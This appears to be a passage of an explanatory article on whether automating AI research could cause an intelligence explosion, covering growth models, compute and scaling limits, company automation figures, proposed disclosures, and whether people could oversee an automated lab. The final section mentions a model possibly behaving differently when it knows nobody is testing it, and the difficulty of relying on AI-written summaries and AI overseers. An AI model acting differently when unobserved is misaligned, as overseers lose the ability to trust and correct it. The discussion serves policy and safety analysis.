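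Learning more from small tests could ease compute limits. If an experiment with a thousandth of the compute accurately predicted the full-size result, a company could run a thousand such experiments with the compute needed for one full-size experiment. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) note that some extrapolations from very small models already work and that further research might improve them. They regard the evidence on compute as mixed.

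The most recent model, in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026), separates two ways better AI replaces human labour. Greater efficiency gives more AI research work per chip, while greater capability reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. The model leaves out experimental compute, so it can't settle this dispute.

### When ideas get harder to find

Even with plenty of compute, progress may slow as researchers use up the easy ideas. Chan and colleagues model this with

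d*A*/d*t* = *A*<sup>1−β</sup>*E*<sup>λ</sup>,

where *A* is the quality of AI software and *E* is research effort. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps, and β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. If AI does all the research, *E* grows in proportion to *A*, and the growth rate of *A* is proportional to *A*<sup>λ−β</sup>. Progress therefore accelerates if λ is greater than β and slows down if it is smaller.

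Using earlier estimates from three areas of AI research, Chan and colleagues take λ as 1.40 and β as 1.01. Each doubling of software quality then makes progress 2<sup>0.39</sup> ≈ 1.31 times as fast, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. If the first takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take

4.5 × (1 − 0.76<sup>9</sup>) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months,

by which time progress is more than ten times as fast. A year's progress at the old pace would take about five weeks.

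This calculation assumes full automation and no shortage of compute or data. The underlying estimates are very uncertain, and for two of the three areas the plausible range includes values at which progress would slow down. The estimates come from years when compute was growing rapidly, so some of the gains attributed to researchers may have come from more chips.

Economic growth could add a second feedback loop, as AI companies spend their extra income on more chips and research. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes this loop in a simple simulation. Growth becomes infinite within six years when software research is fully automated and other sectors are 5% automated. No real economy can grow infinitely fast, so the result is best read as a sign that feedback outweighs diminishing returns in the model.

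Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* argues instead that progress will look closer to linear than exponential, because adding agents and compute brings more loss and repetition. Anthropic's agents did converge on the same few ideas. How much this matters again depends on *r*. With *a* = 0.5, if repetition wasted nine-tenths of the 900-fold labour, output would fall from 30 to 9.5 when *r* is close to 0. At *r* = −1 it would hardly change, since most of the labour was already idle.

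### Small gains, large gains and scaling

Progress would be more sudden if it came from a few large discoveries than from many small ones. Suppose a company finds an average of 100 small improvements a year, independently of one another. The yearly number will usually be within about 10 of the average, so progress is smooth and easy to forecast. If progress instead depends on one large discovery every two years on average, a given year has a 61% chance of bringing none, and then a single month may bring several years' worth of progress.

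Most of the known gains from automated search are small. AlphaEvolve's faster kernel cut Gemini's training time by 1%, and Karpathy's 20 changes together cut a small model's training time by 11%. But small gains can add up. According to Cunningham and colleagues, algorithmic progress reduced the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by a factor of 700 in seven years. About 57 successive cuts of 11%, one every six or seven weeks, would have the same effect.

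Karpathy's agent found an 11% improvement in two days, but it is unlikely to keep up that pace, because the easiest improvements come first and some kinds of improvement have a low limit. If a kernel uses a chip at 50% of its maximum efficiency, as in an example from Cunningham and colleagues, search can at most double its speed.

Improving one part of the process also matters less as the other parts come to dominate. Suppose two steps each take half of a training run's compute. Making one of them ten times as efficient reduces the total to 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 of the original, a 1.8-fold improvement. Even making it infinitely efficient would give only a 2-fold improvement. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts", in which AI quickly improves whatever is easy to test and then stalls until it can improve the rest. They expect larger gains in areas such as running models efficiently,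 where results are easy to check, than in architecture design.

Small tests can mislead a search because a change that passes them may stop working at full size. This happened to many programs in the search that produced Lion, and apparently to the method Anthropic tried on Claude Sonnet 4. Retesting at larger scales catches such changes but takes compute.

The other mistake is to reject a change that only helps large models, which is harder to catch because nobody retests rejected changes. Chan and colleagues point out that the transformer gives large gains with a lot of training compute but relatively small ones with little. A search that scored architectures on tiny models might have ranked it below a rival. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that algorithms for the first stage of language-model training improved 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale.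 If much of the progress shows up only in large models, a search that relies on quick experiments would tend to find only the smaller gains.

### What the companies' figures show

AI already does much of the work at the companies that build it. Chan and colleagues report that, by Anthropic's figures, AI wrote over 80% of the company's approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. The share of its research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic says Claude "leads" this work, which it rated using its own models.

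The speedup from automating part of research is limited by how long the rest takes. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would be 1/0.74 ≈ 1.35 times as fast. At 90%, it would be 10 times as fast. This is Amdahl's law, one of several models of automation in *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a workshop report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The calculation may underestimate the speedup, because AI also helps people with the other 74% of the work, or it may overestimate it, because some of what AI does is extra work that nobody would have paid a person to do.

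Cunningham and colleagues test more directly whether the feedback is strong enough for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. On this scale, doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points. They also estimate that efficiency and research effort have both been tripling each year, which in their model means doubling research effort eventually doubles efficiency.

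For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points must therefore at least double research productivity, which requires a gain of about 15% per point. Reports of how much AI helps engineers suggest the gain has been around 9% per point since coding agents appeared. At that rate, 4.5 points raise productivity only about 1.5-fold, and each round of the loop adds less than the one before.

The conclusion is sensitive to the estimates behind it. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithms improve 3-fold a year, but they also list an estimate of 10-fold. Using the 10-fold estimate and leaving everything else unchanged lowers the threshold to about 7%, which is below the current 9%. However, research effort may also have grown faster than they assume, which would raise the threshold. They also think the feedback has been strengthening.

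In a note published by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" (METR, 2026). They can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration, and they don't find the evidence for any one bottleneck overwhelming.

Faster AI research might also improve only a fairly narrow range of capabilities. AI could become very good at optimising algorithms, which are easy to test, without improving as quickly at running a business or developing a drug. In the terms of Cunningham and colleagues, "narrow" capabilities could accelerate while "broad" ones did not. Participants in the CSET workshop disagreed about this. Some thought an AI able to automate its own development would be good at most other things, while others expected it to need a lot of new data for each field.

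### What developers could disclose

Much of the evidence that would settle these questions is inside the companies. Toner and colleagues suggest that developers report, among other things:

- how they divide research spending between staff, AI agents and computing
- how much compute goes to experiments that AI designed
- how large and complex the tasks they delegate to AI are
- how far their internal models are ahead of the ones they have released
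- how quickly their algorithms are improving

Toner and colleagues suggest that companies could report in two tiers, giving detailed information to the government and a more general account to the public. Workshop participants disagreed about whether to make reporting compulsory. Some with government experience said that companies already share a good deal informally, and that a strict law might lead company lawyers to limit what staff can say. Toner and colleagues also suggest protecting whistleblowers who report dangerous but legal activities, which most existing protections don't cover.

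Chan and colleagues go further, suggesting that policymakers consider standard reports to governments and outside auditors, independent tests before a company uses a new system internally, and auditors stationed inside some companies, as American regulators station inspectors at nuclear power plants. They also want companies to report incidents involving internal systems. The group of 22 includes Clune, who argued in 2019 for using search to design AI, and senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic.

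Cunningham and colleagues ask for data that would help estimate the production function. Ideally, a company would give teams random amounts of labour and compute, then compare their progress. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both.

The managers' answers might not help much. With *a* = 0.5, doubling labour raises output 1.41-fold when *r* is close to 0 and 1.33-fold when *r* is −1. Few managers could tell these apart, but with 900 times the labour, output rises 30-fold when *r* is close to 0 and 2-fold when *r* is −1. Experiments with much larger changes in labour, perhaps using AI agents, would be more informative.

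Companies could also report how many experiments they run for each improvement they adopt, and how often improvements found on small models also work on full-size ones. If they needed fewer experiments per improvement on tasks of similar difficulty, that would suggest the search was becoming less blind. This would be an early sign that a fixed supply of chips might not hold back progress for long.

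More data may not produce agreement. Toner and colleagues found that people who expected fast progress and people who expected slow progress could each explain away evidence against their view. If AI can't do a task, those who expect slow progress see a lasting bottleneck, while those who expect fast progress see the next thing to be automated.

### Whether people could keep up

People could not read everything that a large automated laboratory produced. In *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, Lermen (2026) considers 10,000 agents that each write 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) a second. Together they would write almost a trillion tokens a day. A thousand people reading full time could read about 100 million words a day, roughly one ten-thousandth as much.

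People manage human research teams through summaries, results and spot checks, without reading every thought, so this comparison sets too high a standard. Lermen's stronger point is that with AI researchers, another AI would have to write most of the summaries, and people would need a way to know that it is reliable. Building a reliable AI overseer is an unsolved problem in alignment. He also expects people to check less carefully once the first few results turn out to be correct.

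Lermen argues that automation will speed up capabilities work more than alignment work, because capabilities are easier to score. This argument applies less to the failures in Anthropic's August study, which had benchmarks, than to questions such as whether a model would behave differently if it knew that nobody was testing it.

Speed would be a problem even if every result were clear. If progress became ten times as fast, AI would advance as much during a three-month safety review as it used to in two and a half years. The system under review might be obsolete before the reviewers finished. Toner and colleagues expect competition to make this worse, since a company that waits for its reviewers may fall behind one that doesn't.

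A shortage of compute would give people more time. The largest training runs can take three months or more, and a company can afford only a few of them, so reviewers could concentrate on the decision to start each one. Improvements from thousands of small experiments are harder to supervise. Each change may look harmless, and nobody may examine them together until the company combines them in its next large model.
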